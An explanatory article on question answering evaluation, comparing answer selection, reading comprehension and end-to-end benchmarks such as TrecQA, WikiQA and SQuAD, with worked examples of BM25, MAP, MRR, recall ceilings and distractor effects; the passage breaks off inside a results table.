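# Answer selection, reading comprehension and end-to-end question answering: what each benchmark leaves out

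## Three ways of setting the question answering task

A question answering system directly answers a question asked in ordinary language, whereas a search engine would return a list of documents. Much of the research concerns factoid questions, such as "When did Hawaii become a state?", which have a short answer like a date, a name or a place. Researchers test systems on such questions in three settings. In answer selection, the system receives the question and a short list of sentences or passages (the candidates) and picks those that answer it. In reading comprehension, it receives the question and one passage and finds the answer in the passage. In end-to-end question answering, which many papers call open-domain question answering, it receives only the question and a corpus, a large body of documents that it must search.

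### The TREC evaluations and their pipeline

Work on question answering goes back to the 1960s, but its modern form dates from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). TREC added a question answering track in 1999. NIST's *Overview* describes it as the first large-scale evaluation of systems that take questions on any subject, and reports that the most accurate system found a correct response to more than two thirds of the questions. Responses were limited to either 250 bytes, roughly a short paragraph, or 50 bytes. Treating a text as a "bag of words", which means counting which words it contains and ignoring their order, was enough for the long responses, but Voorhees and Tice (2000) found that explicit linguistic processing worked better for the short ones. They also found that human assessors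 legitimately disagreed about which answers were correct, even for short factual questions. The track later widened, and *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2003) reported the first substantial participation in questions that ask for a list or a definition.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Passage Retrieval Algorithms for Question Answering*, by Tellex, Katz and colleagues, describes most TREC systems as having the same four parts and follows the Hawaii question through them with real news text. Question analysis turned the question into a search for "Hawaii", "become" and "state", and classified the expected answer as a date. Document retrieval returned a story about the Hawaii legislature honouring the actor Tom Selleck, another about a stock exchange's plans for a trading facility in Hawaii, and a "Today in History" column that mentioned statehood. Passage retrieval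 split the documents into pieces of about a paragraph and ranked them; one piece concerned Hawaii's part in a lawsuit over asbestos. Answer extraction pulled out short strings and scored them. The highest-scoring string contained the words "1959, the year Hawaii became". The second, with a little over half that score, was about something that Hawaii became the first state to do in 1974.

Each stage of such a pipeline works only on the output of the previous stage. If document retrieval misses every text that gives the date of statehood, the extraction stage cannot find that date.

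In *End-to-End Open-Domain Question Answering with BERTserini*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2019) write that as natural language processing researchers took up question answering, they concentrated on the later stages of the pipeline, where they could study linguistic analysis, and paid less attention to retrieval until they dropped it altogether. Yang and colleagues come from the retrieval side, and they base this account on the design of popular benchmarks, not a count of papers. Still, it fits the 1999 results, in which language analysis helped specifically when systems had to cut an answer down to a few words. It also fits *SQuAD*, in which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) compare their dataset's task to answer extraction, the last step of the pipeline.

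Four benchmarks stand for this shift:

- **TrecQA**, which some papers call QASENT, pairs factoid questions from the TREC tracks with candidate sentences from the output of the track's participants.
- **WikiQA** pairs questions from search-engine logs with candidate sentences from Wikipedia.
- **MS MARCO**, a much larger collection from Microsoft, comes with a short list of candidate passages for each question.
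- **SQuAD**, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has 107,785 questions that paid online workers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles.

Yang and colleagues class TrecQA, WikiQA and MS MARCO as answer selection and SQuAD as reading comprehension. MS MARCO is a slightly awkward fit, because MARCO stands for "machine reading comprehension", but it belongs with the other two because it includes a list of candidates.

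### What each task supplies and what it demands

*Exploring the Effectiveness of Convolutional Neural Networks for Answer Selection* (Sequiera, Baruah and colleagues, 2017) defines answer selection as identifying which sentences in a set of candidates c₁, c₂, … cₙ contain the answer to a question q. This is nominally a classification task, since each candidate either contains the answer or does not. But researchers usually score it as a ranking task, because in a working system answer selection reorders the sentences that an earlier search has found. For the Hawaii question, the candidates might be the sentence from the history column saying that Hawaii "became the 50th state of the union in 1959", a sentence about Selleck and one about asbestos. A system succeeds if it ranks the history sentence first, and it does not have to state the year.

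In SQuAD's version of reading comprehension, the input is a question and one passage, and the output is a span, a run of consecutive words in that passage. A passage of L words has L(L + 1)/2 possible spans, so a passage of 100 words has 5,050. Given the history column, a system must return "1959" and reject 1898, when the United States annexed Hawaii, and 1900, when Hawaii became a territory, along with the years of several unrelated anniversaries. Picking the right year takes some reading, but someone has already chosen the column, and in the original SQuAD the passage always contains the answer.

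*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) defines the end-to-end task by splitting the documents of a corpus into passages p₁, p₂, … p_M and requiring a span from any one of them that answers the question. Its corpus, the English Wikipedia, came to 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. Running a slow, thorough model over all of them for each question would take too long, so a retriever first selects k passages, usually between 20 and 100, and a reader looks for the answer in those. In this task, the system receives only the Hawaii question and has to find the history column, or some other text with the date, among all the stories that mention Hawaii and states for other reasons.

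Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, write the same thing as a sum. If b is a block of text in the corpus and s a span within it, the score of that span as an answer to q is

S(b, s, q) = S_retr(b, q) + S_read(b, s, q),

and the system returns the span with the highest total. They worked with over 13 million blocks and over 2,000 possible spans in each, which makes more than 26 billion possible answers; TrecQA's test set has about 15 candidates per question. The notation also makes plain what a fixed search engine does to the reader. Blocks among the engine's top k get a retrieval score of 0 and all others get minus infinity, so a span outside the top k loses however well it would have read. The practical cost can be large. Karpukhin and colleagues cite a fall in SQuAD scores from above 80% to below 40% when systems must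 find the passage themselves.

| Task | What the system is given | What it produces | What the score measures | What goes untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer selection | A question and a list of candidates | A ranking of the candidates | How high the correct candidates stand (MAP, MRR) | Finding the candidates in a corpus; stating the answer itself |
| Reading comprehension | A question and one passage | A span of the passage | Agreement with reference answers (exact match, token F1) | Finding the passage; telling a useful passage from a useless one |
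| End-to-end question answering | A question and a corpus | An answer | Agreement with reference answers; often also recall at k for the retriever | Which component failed, unless researchers score the components separately |

End-to-end systems differ in where their text comes from. Lee and colleagues treat the source of evidence as the system designer's choice rather than part of the task, and they sort earlier work by the source used in training and in testing. "Fixed search" below means what they call heuristic evidence, a closed set of documents from a conventional search engine.

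| Setting | Text in training | Text in testing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Given | Given | SQuAD |
| Unsupervised question answering | None | None | GPT-2, a language model that answers from what it learned in training |
| Strongly supervised question answering | Given | Fixed search | DrQA, a system from 2017 with a reader that learned from SQuAD |
| Closed-retrieval question answering | Fixed search | Fixed search | TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions |
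| Open-retrieval question answering | Learned search | Learned search | ORQA, the system of Lee and colleagues |

In the DrQA row, the reader trains on passages that people have chosen but then has to work on whatever a search engine returns, which may include many passages with no answer in them. The last two rows differ in whether training can improve retrieval. A fixed search engine limits the score, and the only way to raise that limit is to retrieve more text, whereas a trainable retriever can learn to find passages it used to miss. Answer selection has no row, but it would sit beside reading comprehension because the text is given throughout.

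Evaluations still divide the work along these lines. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a track for systems that search a corpus and then write an answer with citations, in response to requests two or three sentences long. In the retrieval task, participants return only a ranked list of 100 passages. In the "augmented generation" task, they write an answer of at most 400 words from a ranked list that the organisers fix to isolate the writing. Two retrievers supply the passages for this list, and further models reorder them. In the full task, participants also bring their own search components.

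### BM25 and learned retrievers

The usual baseline for a retriever is BM25, a scoring formula from the 1990s. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2021) explain each part of it in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*. BM25 scores a document by adding up one term for each question word the document contains, and each term is the product of two numbers.

One number is the word's weight, which depends on how rare the word is in the corpus. In a corpus of a million documents, a word that occurs in 1,000 of them has a weight of about 6.9, and a word that occurs in 100,000 has a weight of about 2.2. If "Hawaii" is the rare word and "state" the common one, a match on "Hawaii" counts about three times as much as a match on "state".

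The other number rises with how often the word occurs in the document, but each further occurrence adds less. At the settings Karpukhin and colleagues used, and in a document of average length, one occurrence gives 1, two give 1.31 and ten give 1.74, and the number stays below 1.9 however often the word occurs. Any word is likely to occur more often in a long document, so a correction for length lowers these values there. In a document of twice the average length, one occurrence gives 0.84. According to Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25*, an older model without these adjustments worked reasonably well on short catalogue records of similar length, but full-text collections need them.

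Several studies of answer selection use a word-overlap baseline, a simpler relative of BM25 that scores a candidate by the question words it contains. The stronger version uses inverse document frequency (idf) weighting, which gives rare words more weight, as BM25 does.

All these methods need the question and the passage to share words. In an example from Karpukhin and colleagues, a keyword search has trouble connecting the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" to a passage that says Sala Baker played "the villain Sauron". A learned retriever, or dense retriever, uses a trained neural network to turn the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers), then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. It can place "bad guy" near "villain".

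BM25 also varies between programs, which differ in the variant of the formula they use, how they clean the text and their settings. Lin and colleagues point to two BM25 rankings for MS MARCO that score 0.186 and 0.165 on the same measure, so a reported gain over "BM25" depends partly on which version was used as the baseline.

### How the scores work

*Mean reciprocal rank (MRR)* depends only on the rank of the first correct candidate for each question. A question scores 1 if that candidate is ranked first, 1/2 if second and 1/4 if fourth. For two questions whose first correct candidates are ranked first and fourth, MRR is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

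*Mean average precision (MAP)* takes account of every correct candidate. Suppose a question has two, at ranks 1 and 4. At rank 1, one candidate out of one is correct, so the precision is 1. At rank 4, two out of four are correct, so the precision is 0.5. The average precision for the question is 0.75, and MAP is the mean of the average precisions over all questions. If the corpus also holds a third correct sentence that the search never returned, its precision counts as zero, and the average falls to (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5. This cannot happen when the candidate list is supplied, because every correct candidate that counts is already in the ranking and only the order affects the score.

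*Recall at k* scores the retriever alone. If the top 20 passages contain the answer for three questions out of four, recall at 20 is 75%. Karpukhin and colleagues call this top-k retrieval accuracy. In search engine research, "recall" usually means the share of all relevant documents that a search returns. A search that returns two of ten relevant documents has a recall of 20% in that sense, but for question answering it counts as a full success if either document contains the answer.

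A program often checks whether a retrieved passage answers a question by searching it for the answer's text, which can make a retriever look better than it is. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question asking how many districts the state of Alabama has, with the answer "seven". A passage saying that Alabama is one of seven states with a certain tax on food contains the word "seven" but doesn't answer the question.

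*Exact match* is the share of questions for which the system's answer matches one of the reference answers after minor normalisation. For SQuAD, normalisation means ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", so "the Normans" matches "Normans".

*Token F1* gives partial credit. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case where one person marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the reference, the shorter answer contains two of its four words (not counting "the") and nothing else. Its precision is 2/2 and its recall is 2/4, so F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67, while exact match is 0. Cases like this are the main reason people scored only 77.0% on exact match in SQuAD's test set, against 86.8% on F1.

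All of these scores depend on labels that people made beforehand. Assessors can label every candidate in a short list, but they can read only a small part of a corpus of millions of passages, so a retriever will return texts that nobody has judged. Lin and colleagues note that most scoring programs count such texts as wrong, so a system may score badly because it found good passages that the assessors never saw.

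## What follows by argument from a score on given candidates

Some consequences of supplying the text in advance follow from arithmetic, before anyone runs an experiment. Consider a system with a retriever and a reader. Let R be the retriever's recall at k, a the reader's accuracy on the questions for which the retrieved text contains the answer, and b its accuracy on the remaining ones. Then

end-to-end accuracy = R·a + (1 − R)·b.

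This is a weighted average over two groups of questions, so it holds exactly for every such system. If the retriever succeeds on 80% of questions, and the reader correctly answers 50% of those and 10% of the others, the whole system scores 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.42.

### Recall as a ceiling

For a reader that copies a span out of the retrieved text, b is zero, and recall is an upper limit on the score. Yang and colleagues used recall this way to analyse their system BERTserini, in which the language model BERT reads paragraphs that BM25 has found in Wikipedia. With 100 paragraphs per question, recall was 85.8% and exact match 38.6%, so a is 0.386/0.858, or about 0.45. Perfect retrieval with the same a would have added about 6 points, and perfect reading of the paragraphs already retrieved about 47. On these figures, retrieval was not what held the system back, as Yang and colleagues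 also concluded. The stage that a benchmark omits need not be the weak one, but a score on supplied text can't show whether it is.

Readers built on large language models can exceed the ceiling. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the text given to the model held enough information for a definite answer, using an automatic rater that was right on 93% of 115 hand-labelled cases. The strongest models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the text was insufficient. Memory of the training data does not fully explain this, because many of these correct answers remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer without any text. Insufficient text is not quite the same as failed retrieval, since a text can hold one of two facts that a question needs. Still, setting b to zero for these readers would be a mistake.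 A higher b also makes a better retriever less valuable, because each extra point of recall adds only a − b points of accuracy.

### What a gold passage leaves unmeasured

A benchmark that supplies the gold passage involves no retriever, so it cannot measure R. It does not measure a either. In an end-to-end system, the reader must find the answer among other passages that the retriever chose because they resemble the question, and these can mislead it. SQuAD leaves those passages out. The gold-passage score also averages over all questions, while a covers only those for which retrieval succeeded. Those questions may be easier, for instance because they share more words with their passages, and this could raise a while the other passages lower it.

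Answer selection comes closer to a, since its lists contain wrong candidates. But the match is good only if those candidates resemble the ones a retriever would return, in kind and in number.

How much the competitors matter depends on how misleading they are. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a question with one irrelevant passage and told it to decline if the passage held no answer. They define the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answers anyway, and they call a passage a hard distractor if that probability is above 0.8 and a weak one if it is below 0.2. They then put a distractor next to the gold passage, using questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

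| Reader | Gold passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 |

On the gold passage alone, the largest model comes fourth, behind one with less than a twentieth of its parameters. With one hard distractor, it comes first. Of the 21 pairs of models, nine change order between the first column of scores and the last. Some of these pairs are less than a point apart, and Amiraz and colleagues tested only each model's fall in score for statistical significance, so individual swaps may be noise. The falls range from 5.9 to 11.5 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

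In one of their examples, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the gold passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A language model wrote that distractor on request, but ordinary search also returns hard ones. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages a stronger retriever returns are more distracting than those from a weaker one. This makes sense, because an irrelevant passage has to look a lot like an answer for a good retriever to return it. An improvement in R can therefore lower a.

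The number of distractors also matters, but the harm is not proportional to it. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) always kept the gold passage in the input, held the total length fixed, and varied the share of the surrounding text that consisted of hard distractors, which were on-topic passages retrieved by BM25 that did not contain the answer. The rest was filler, such as a repeated sentence about grass and sky. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, with inputs of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the first tenth of the distractors accounted for 58% of the total loss, compared with the 10% expected if each distractor did equal harm.

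They explain the shape by the way these models distribute attention. A model gives each token in its input a weight, and the weights sum to one, so passages compete for a fixed total. Let h be the share of hard distractors and r the weight of a hard distractor relative to filler. In a long input, the weight left for the gold passage is then roughly proportional to

1 / (1 + h(r − 1)).

With r = 30, a share of one tenth cuts the gold passage's weight to 1/3.9, or 26% of its starting value. Replacing all the remaining filler lowers it by only another 23 points, to 3%. A gold-passage score corresponds to h = 0, beside the steepest part of the curve, so it is a poor guide even to conditions that differ only slightly. The inputs in this study were much longer than the 20 to 100 short passages a reader usually receives, so the size of the effect may differ with those shorter inputs.

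### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose there are two readers, X and Y, and a retriever with a recall of 0.85. On gold passages X scores 0.80 and Y scores 0.74, so a reading comprehension leaderboard puts X ahead. Among retrieved passages X is right on 0.45 of the questions whose answer is present, and Y on 0.55. If neither can answer without the right text, the end-to-end scores are

X: 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.38

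Y: 0.85 × 0.55 = 0.47.

These numbers are invented, though X's are close to BERTserini's. X would need a b 57 points higher than Y's to catch up, because it can make up the difference on only 15% of the questions.

A reversal can also come from b. Amiraz and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on questions with five passages each. For the first copy, the passages were the top results of an ordinary retriever. For the second, they were very distracting passages, and in half of the examples none contained the answer. When the answer was present at test time, the first copy scored 62.4% and the second 59.8%. When it was absent, they scored 21.0% and 32.0%. Overall, the second copy scored higher, 49.4% to 46.9%. These totals imply that the answer was present for about 63% of the test questions. That share comes from how the researchers mixed their test set, not from the recall of any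 one retriever, but many real searches have no higher recall.

When systems have different retrievers, a better reader can score lower because its retriever finds the answer less often. Yang and colleagues list an earlier system, MINIMAL, with a recall of 64.0% and an exact match of 34.7%. Its implied a is 0.54, above BERTserini's 0.45, but BERTserini still scores higher overall.

### When a component ranking carries over

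Given the same retriever, X beats Y end to end exactly when

R(a_X − a_Y) + (1 − R)(b_X − b_Y) > 0.

If b is zero for both readers, R does not affect which one ranks higher, so leaving out retrieval does not by itself change the ranking. The ranking goes wrong when the leading reader loses so many more points than its rival in the move from gold passages to retrieved ones that its lead disappears. In the invented example, X loses 35 points in the move and Y loses 19, a difference of 16 points, which is enough to erase X's 6-point lead on gold passages but would not have erased a lead of 20.

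A ranking of two readers on gold passages should hold on retrieved passages if both receive the same ones, the gap between the readers is wide, distractors hurt them about equally, and neither is much better at answering when retrieval fails. The last condition matters less as recall rises. The assumption of equal harm has some support, since Amiraz and colleagues found that different models tend to be misled by the same passages, but the amount of harm still differs a good deal between models in their table.

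Rankings of retrievers need similar conditions to carry over to end-to-end accuracy. With a fixed reader, higher recall brings higher accuracy if a is greater than b and the extra text leaves both unchanged. In BERTserini, going from 29 paragraphs to 100 raised recall from 75.0% to 85.8%. Had a stayed the same, exact match would have risen from 36.6% to 41.9%, but it reached only 38.6%. *UnitedQA* (2021) reports a similar result for another reader that copies spans, which turned only about half of the gain in recall into correct answers. The paper suggests noise in the added passages as the likely cause. Alternatively, the questions whose answers appear only further down the list may be harder. Even within retrieval, results for one stage may not transfer. Tellex and colleagues found that the relative performance of passage-ranking methods varied with the search engine that supplied the documents.

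### The uniform prior

An early paper on answer selection states the assumption behind the task openly. Wang, Smith and Mitamura (2007), in *What is the Jeopardy Model?*, leave retrieval aside and work on selection alone, with sentences as candidates. Writing c for a candidate and q for the question, the aim is to find the c with the highest probability p(c | q). By Bayes' rule,

p(c | q) ∝ p(q | c) · p(c).

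The term p(q | c) measures how plausibly the question could arise from the candidate sentence through changes in grammar and wording. The prior p(c) is the probability of the candidate before it is compared with the question. The candidates are "assumed to be generated by an external extraction system". Wang and colleagues point out that the prior could come from this system's scores or from the reputation of the source document. For simplicity, they use neither and give every candidate the same prior.

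A uniform prior gives every candidate the same retrieval score, so it discards the retriever's ranking. Suppose the grammatical model scores two sentences 3 to 2, and the retriever scores them 1 to 3. With a uniform prior, the first sentence wins. With the retriever's scores as the prior, the products are 3 × 1 and 2 × 3, so the second sentence wins by 2 to 1. Taking logarithms turns each product into the sum of a reading score and a retrieval score, as in the formula of Lee and colleagues.

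BERTserini ranks spans by a weighted average of the BM25 score and the reader's score. Yang and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on 1,000 training questions and chose 0.5, where a weight of 1 would have ignored the retriever. This means the retriever's score was still useful when combined with the reader's, but not that the two matter equally, because they are on different scales.

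Leaving it out made sense in 2007. For the question "Who is the leader of France?", Wang and colleagues quote a sentence about Henri Hadjenberg, "who is the leader of France's Jewish community". This sentence contains every keyword in the right order but gives the wrong answer, while a correct sentence mentions only "French President Jacques Chirac". A search engine that counts words would favour the Hadjenberg sentence, and a researcher testing whether grammar helps would not want that preference mixed in. The uniform prior was reasonable for that experiment, but it became a limitation once answer selection was a standard task in its own right, where, as Yang and colleagues put it, the source of the candidates "lies outside the problem formulation".

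### The case for fixed candidates

With fixed candidates, a group can test an idea about reading without indexing millions of passages or paying for a search service, and anyone can repeat the test later on identical input. Comparing readers also takes fewer questions. If b is zero and recall is 50%, every reader scores zero on half of the questions in an end-to-end test, so the test needs about twice as many questions to get the same number that can distinguish between readers.

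According to TREC's *Question Answering Collections*, some groups that wanted to take part in the question answering track had no document retrieval system. The organisers gave them ranked lists from an existing search engine, with 200 documents per question in the first year and 1,000 in the next two. These groups did not have to run a search engine, but its failures still affected their scores because the documents with the answer were not always on the list. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) describes a similar arrangement in a later ranking track that used MS MARCO data. In one subtask, all participants reordered the same 100 candidates, which made their results easier to compare. Another subtask required retrieval from the whole collection.

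The argument for control is at least as strong for current systems. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) object to testing research agents (language models that search repeatedly before answering) on the live web. Commercial search services charge fees, do not disclose their methods and change over time, so nobody can repeat an experiment or tell how much of a score is due to the search engine. Chen and colleagues instead assembled a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents for 830 questions. With BM25, GPT-5 answered 55.9% correctly and o3 answered 49.3%. With a learned retriever, they reached 70.1% and 63.5%. GPT-5 leads by 6.6 points with either retriever, but o3 with the learned retriever beats GPT-5 with BM25, so a comparison in which each model came with its own search engine could have picked the wrong model.

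This follows a longer tradition of laboratory testing. In the 1960s, the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and his colleagues at Cranfield, in England, compared ways of indexing a library, using 1,400 documents and 225 requests. A test in this style has a fixed set of documents, a set of requests, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each request. Boyd-Graber's *The Cranfield Paradigm* explains that this was a major change because researchers had previously needed a new, expensive user study each time they adjusted a system.

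In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees defends such tests as cheaper and more diagnostic than user studies, though she acknowledges that they are necessarily an abstraction. She argues that only comparisons between systems on the same collection are meaningful, and that a collection is reliable if it predicts the relative worth of different approaches. In *On Test Collections for Adaptive Information Retrieval*, Voorhees (2008) calls the abstract task necessary but not sufficient for real users' tasks. She warns that adding even a little detail about the user can make experiments much less sensitive or much more expensive.

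There is evidence that the method works. According to the article *TREC* in *Communications of the ACM*, the developers of the SMART search system kept a frozen copy from each of the first eight TREC evaluations and ran every copy on every year's collection. The latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest.

This defence covers less than it may seem to, however, because a system tested on a Cranfield collection still has to search all the documents, whereas answer selection fixes a short list that somebody has already searched for. By 1990, according to the same article, operators of commercial search systems doubted that results on even these full collections would hold for much larger ones, and TREC grew out of an effort to build bigger collections. BrowseComp-Plus also tests search, and its corpus shows that repeatable experiments do not require fixed candidates, although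 building the corpus took 14 student annotators more than 400 hours.

### Two aims of evaluation

How much the missing search matters depends on the purpose of the test. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber (2021) distinguish two purposes in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering*. In the Cranfield paradigm, users ask questions because they want to learn something, and a good system answers them. In the Manchester paradigm, which they name partly after Alan Turing's work at the University of Manchester, questions test how intelligent the answerer is, and the questioner, such as an examiner or a quiz host, usually knows the answer already.

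Supplying the text is often right for a Manchester test. One such test is the Winograd schema, which gives a system a sentence such as "the trophy would not fit in the brown case because it was too big" and asks what was too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the case. The sentence contains everything the system needs, so adding a search engine would only make the result harder to interpret. By the same reasoning, a fixed passage fairly tests whether a system understands what it reads.

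Users in the Cranfield paradigm have a question and no passage, so the full sum, R·a + (1 − R)·b, matters to them, at the recall of the search engine they use. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber place MS MARCO in this paradigm because its questions come from people searching online. Its supplied candidates fit the paradigm less well, since they let the system skip a search that the original users needed.

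The two aims overlap, and Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber accept that work on one often helps the other. But they think moving between the two aims may have been one reason IBM's Watson struggled as a commercial product after beating two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* They ask researchers to say plainly why they work on question answering, so that the aim can guide the choice of test.

SQuAD fits neither aim well. Its question writers knew the answers, as quiz setters do, but they were paid workers writing as fast as they could with the passage in front of them, and they left clues that let systems take shortcuts. The fixed passage suits a test of understanding, but these clues weaken the test.

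## How the candidate sentences of TrecQA and WikiQA were chosen

TrecQA began as a set of sentences that Wang and colleagues put together in 2007 to test their grammatical model. They took the candidates from TREC, whose organisers had published each year's questions, patterns for recognising the answers, and a pool of documents that the participating teams had returned.

### From TREC's document pools to TrecQA

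The training questions come from TREC 8 to TREC 12 (1999–2003), and the development and test questions from TREC 13 (2004). Wang and colleagues prepared the development and test questions as follows:

1. They took the pool of documents for each question.
2. They kept only sentences that contain at least one of the question's non-stopwords. Stopwords are very common words such as "the" and "of".
3. People judged which of these sentences answer the question.
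4. Of the 230 questions, they dropped 27 that had no correct candidate and 19 that had no incorrect one.
5. They dropped candidates of more than 40 words, because parsing long sentences took too much computing time.

This left 84 questions for development and 100 for testing. Wang and colleagues report averages of 3.6 correct and 20.0 incorrect candidates per test question. They apparently computed these averages before applying the length limit, since their final test set has only 17 candidates per question. Other versions of TrecQA have slightly different counts.

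TrecQA's human judgments are one of its strengths. For the question "When did James Dean die?", one sentence in the pool reports Dean's death in a car collision in 1955. Another, from the same document, says that a studio asked him to be a technical adviser on a film in 1955. Under TREC's rules, a system that took "1955" from the second sentence would have received full credit, because the document supports the answer. TrecQA counts the second sentence as a wrong answer. Both sentences contain "James" and "Dean" but not "die", so counting the words they share with the question cannot separate them.

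The pool was much better than the output of a typical search. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, reports 63 runs from 28 participants. Teams answered each factoid question with a short string and one document, so the pool probably consists of documents that some complete system had already chosen as the source of its answer. A model tested on TrecQA starts from the combined results of all these teams, whose accuracy varied widely. The best run got 77.0% of the questions right, while the best run of the tenth-placed group got 21.3%.

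### The questions that dropped out

Wang and colleagues removed the 46 questions because every ranking method gets the same score on them, zero if no candidate is correct and one if all are. This is reasonable when the aim is to compare rankings, but the 27 questions without a correct candidate include any question for which the teams' searches missed every document with the answer, or the word filter in step 2 removed the only sentence that gave it. A TrecQA score therefore leaves out such questions, on which a system that had to do its own search would fail.

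Search and filtering may account for few of the 27 questions. Voorhees reports that 22 of the 230 questions had no known answer anywhere in the news collection. If all 22 are among the 27, search and filtering together account for only five. But an answer is "known" only if an assessor or a team found it, so everyone may have missed the answers to some of the 22. NIST's staff had already cut many draft questions because the collection did not contain their answers.

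Losses of individual correct sentences are harder to detect, because a question stays in TrecQA as long as one correct candidate remains, and the published counts don't show how many others the searches missed or the filter removed.

### What the word filter removes

Yang, Yih and Meek (2015), in *WIKIQA*, illustrate the filter with the question "How did Seminole war end?" A correct answer is "Ultimately, the Spanish Crown ceded the colony to United States rule." This sentence contains none of the question's content words ("Seminole", "war" and "end"), so the filter would remove it before anyone judged it. Gupta, Kohail and Bhattacharyya (2018), in *Combining Graph-based Dependency Features with Convolutional Neural Network for Answer Triggering*, give another example from WikiQA, "what can sql 2005 do?", where the correct answer is that the product's main function is to store and retrieve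 data.

The filter removes both correct and incorrect sentences, but only the loss of correct ones favours word counting. A method that counts shared words ranks a sentence with none of them at the bottom of the list. Removing an incorrect sentence from the bottom does not change that method's score, and it may help other methods, which might have ranked the sentence higher. Removing a correct sentence helps word counting, which would have ranked that answer last.

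WikiQA does not have this filter, so it gives an idea of how many correct answers the filter could remove. Yang, Yih and Meek found that 20.3% of WikiQA's correct sentences, about 299 of 1,473, share no content word with their question. Removing them would leave 1,174 correct sentences for the 1,242 questions that now have at least one. At least 68 questions would then have no answer, and TrecQA's rules would exclude them.

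Wang and colleagues used a looser filter for TrecQA's training data, adding sentences that matched the answer pattern. A model could therefore learn from an answer like the Seminole one, but would never have to find one in the test.

Word counting does well on the filtered set. In *Question Answering Using Enhanced Lexical Semantic Models*, Yih, Chang and colleagues (2013) tested a word-overlap baseline with idf weighting. It got a MAP of 0.598, close to the 0.603 of the grammatical model by Wang and colleagues. A random order scored 0.397, and the highest possible score was 0.944 because the scoring program marked four of the 72 test questions wrong for every system.

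### WikiQA's questions and candidates

Yang, Yih and Meek built WikiQA to avoid this bias. They took Bing's query logs from May 2010 to July 2011 and picked out queries that began with a question word such as "what" or "how" or ended in a question mark. After they removed false matches, such as the title of the television series *How I Met Your Mother*, about 2% of all queries remained. They kept only those that at least five different users had typed and that had led to clicks on Wikipedia, then sampled from these by frequency. The final set has 3,047 questions.

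WikiQA's candidates for a question are all the sentences in the summary at the top of the Wikipedia page that users had clicked, whether or not they share any words with the question. Three paid online workers judged each question. They first decided whether the summary answered it and, if it did, ticked each sentence that was an answer by itself. Where they disagreed, other workers checked the labels, and the majority decided.

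Of the 29,258 sentences, 1,473 are correct answers. For 1,805 questions, or 59%, the summary contains no answer. The workers saw only the summary, so the answer may still appear further down the page.

### The search behind the click

WikiQA still leaves out retrieval, because Bing had already ranked the page that the candidate sentences come from, and people who wanted the answer had chosen to open it. Each question also had to lead to a click on a Wikipedia page, which excludes questions for which nobody found a promising one.

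Jurczyk, Deshmane and Choi (2018), in *Analysis of Wikipedia-based Corpora for Question Answering*, tried to find the answers without the user clicks that linked WikiQA's questions to Wikipedia pages. They indexed 28.7 million Wikipedia paragraphs with Lucene, an open-source search engine, and used each question as the query. For WikiQA, the paragraph with the labelled answer was among the top five results for 12.5% of questions and among the top 20 for 22.4%. For SQuAD, the figures were 35.1% and 46.7%. Jurczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to question length. WikiQA's questions average 6.4 words, compared with 11.3 for SQuAD's, so a keyword search has fewer words to match.

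These figures understate how often the search found an answer, because a different paragraph that answers the question in other words counts as a miss. Lucene is also a weaker retriever than Bing, which could learn from its users' behaviour. Even so, with this kind of search, finding the page that WikiQA supplies is harder than finding the passage that SQuAD supplies.

### The reversal

Yang, Yih and Meek ran the same seven methods on TrecQA and WikiQA. Two count the words shared by the question and the sentence, with and without idf weighting. A third, the system of Yih and colleagues, also matches synonyms and related words. The next two compare the whole question with the whole sentence. One uses paragraph vectors, which a model learns from text without labelled answers, and the other uses a convolutional neural network, which learns from labelled examples to combine neighbouring words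 into one vector for each text. The last two methods add word counts to the paragraph vectors and to the network. The scores are MAP, and for WikiQA they cover only questions that have an answer among the candidates.

| Method | TrecQA | WikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 0.592 | 0.489 |
| Weighted word count | 0.610 | 0.510 |
| Word matching with synonyms and related words | 0.695 | 0.599 |
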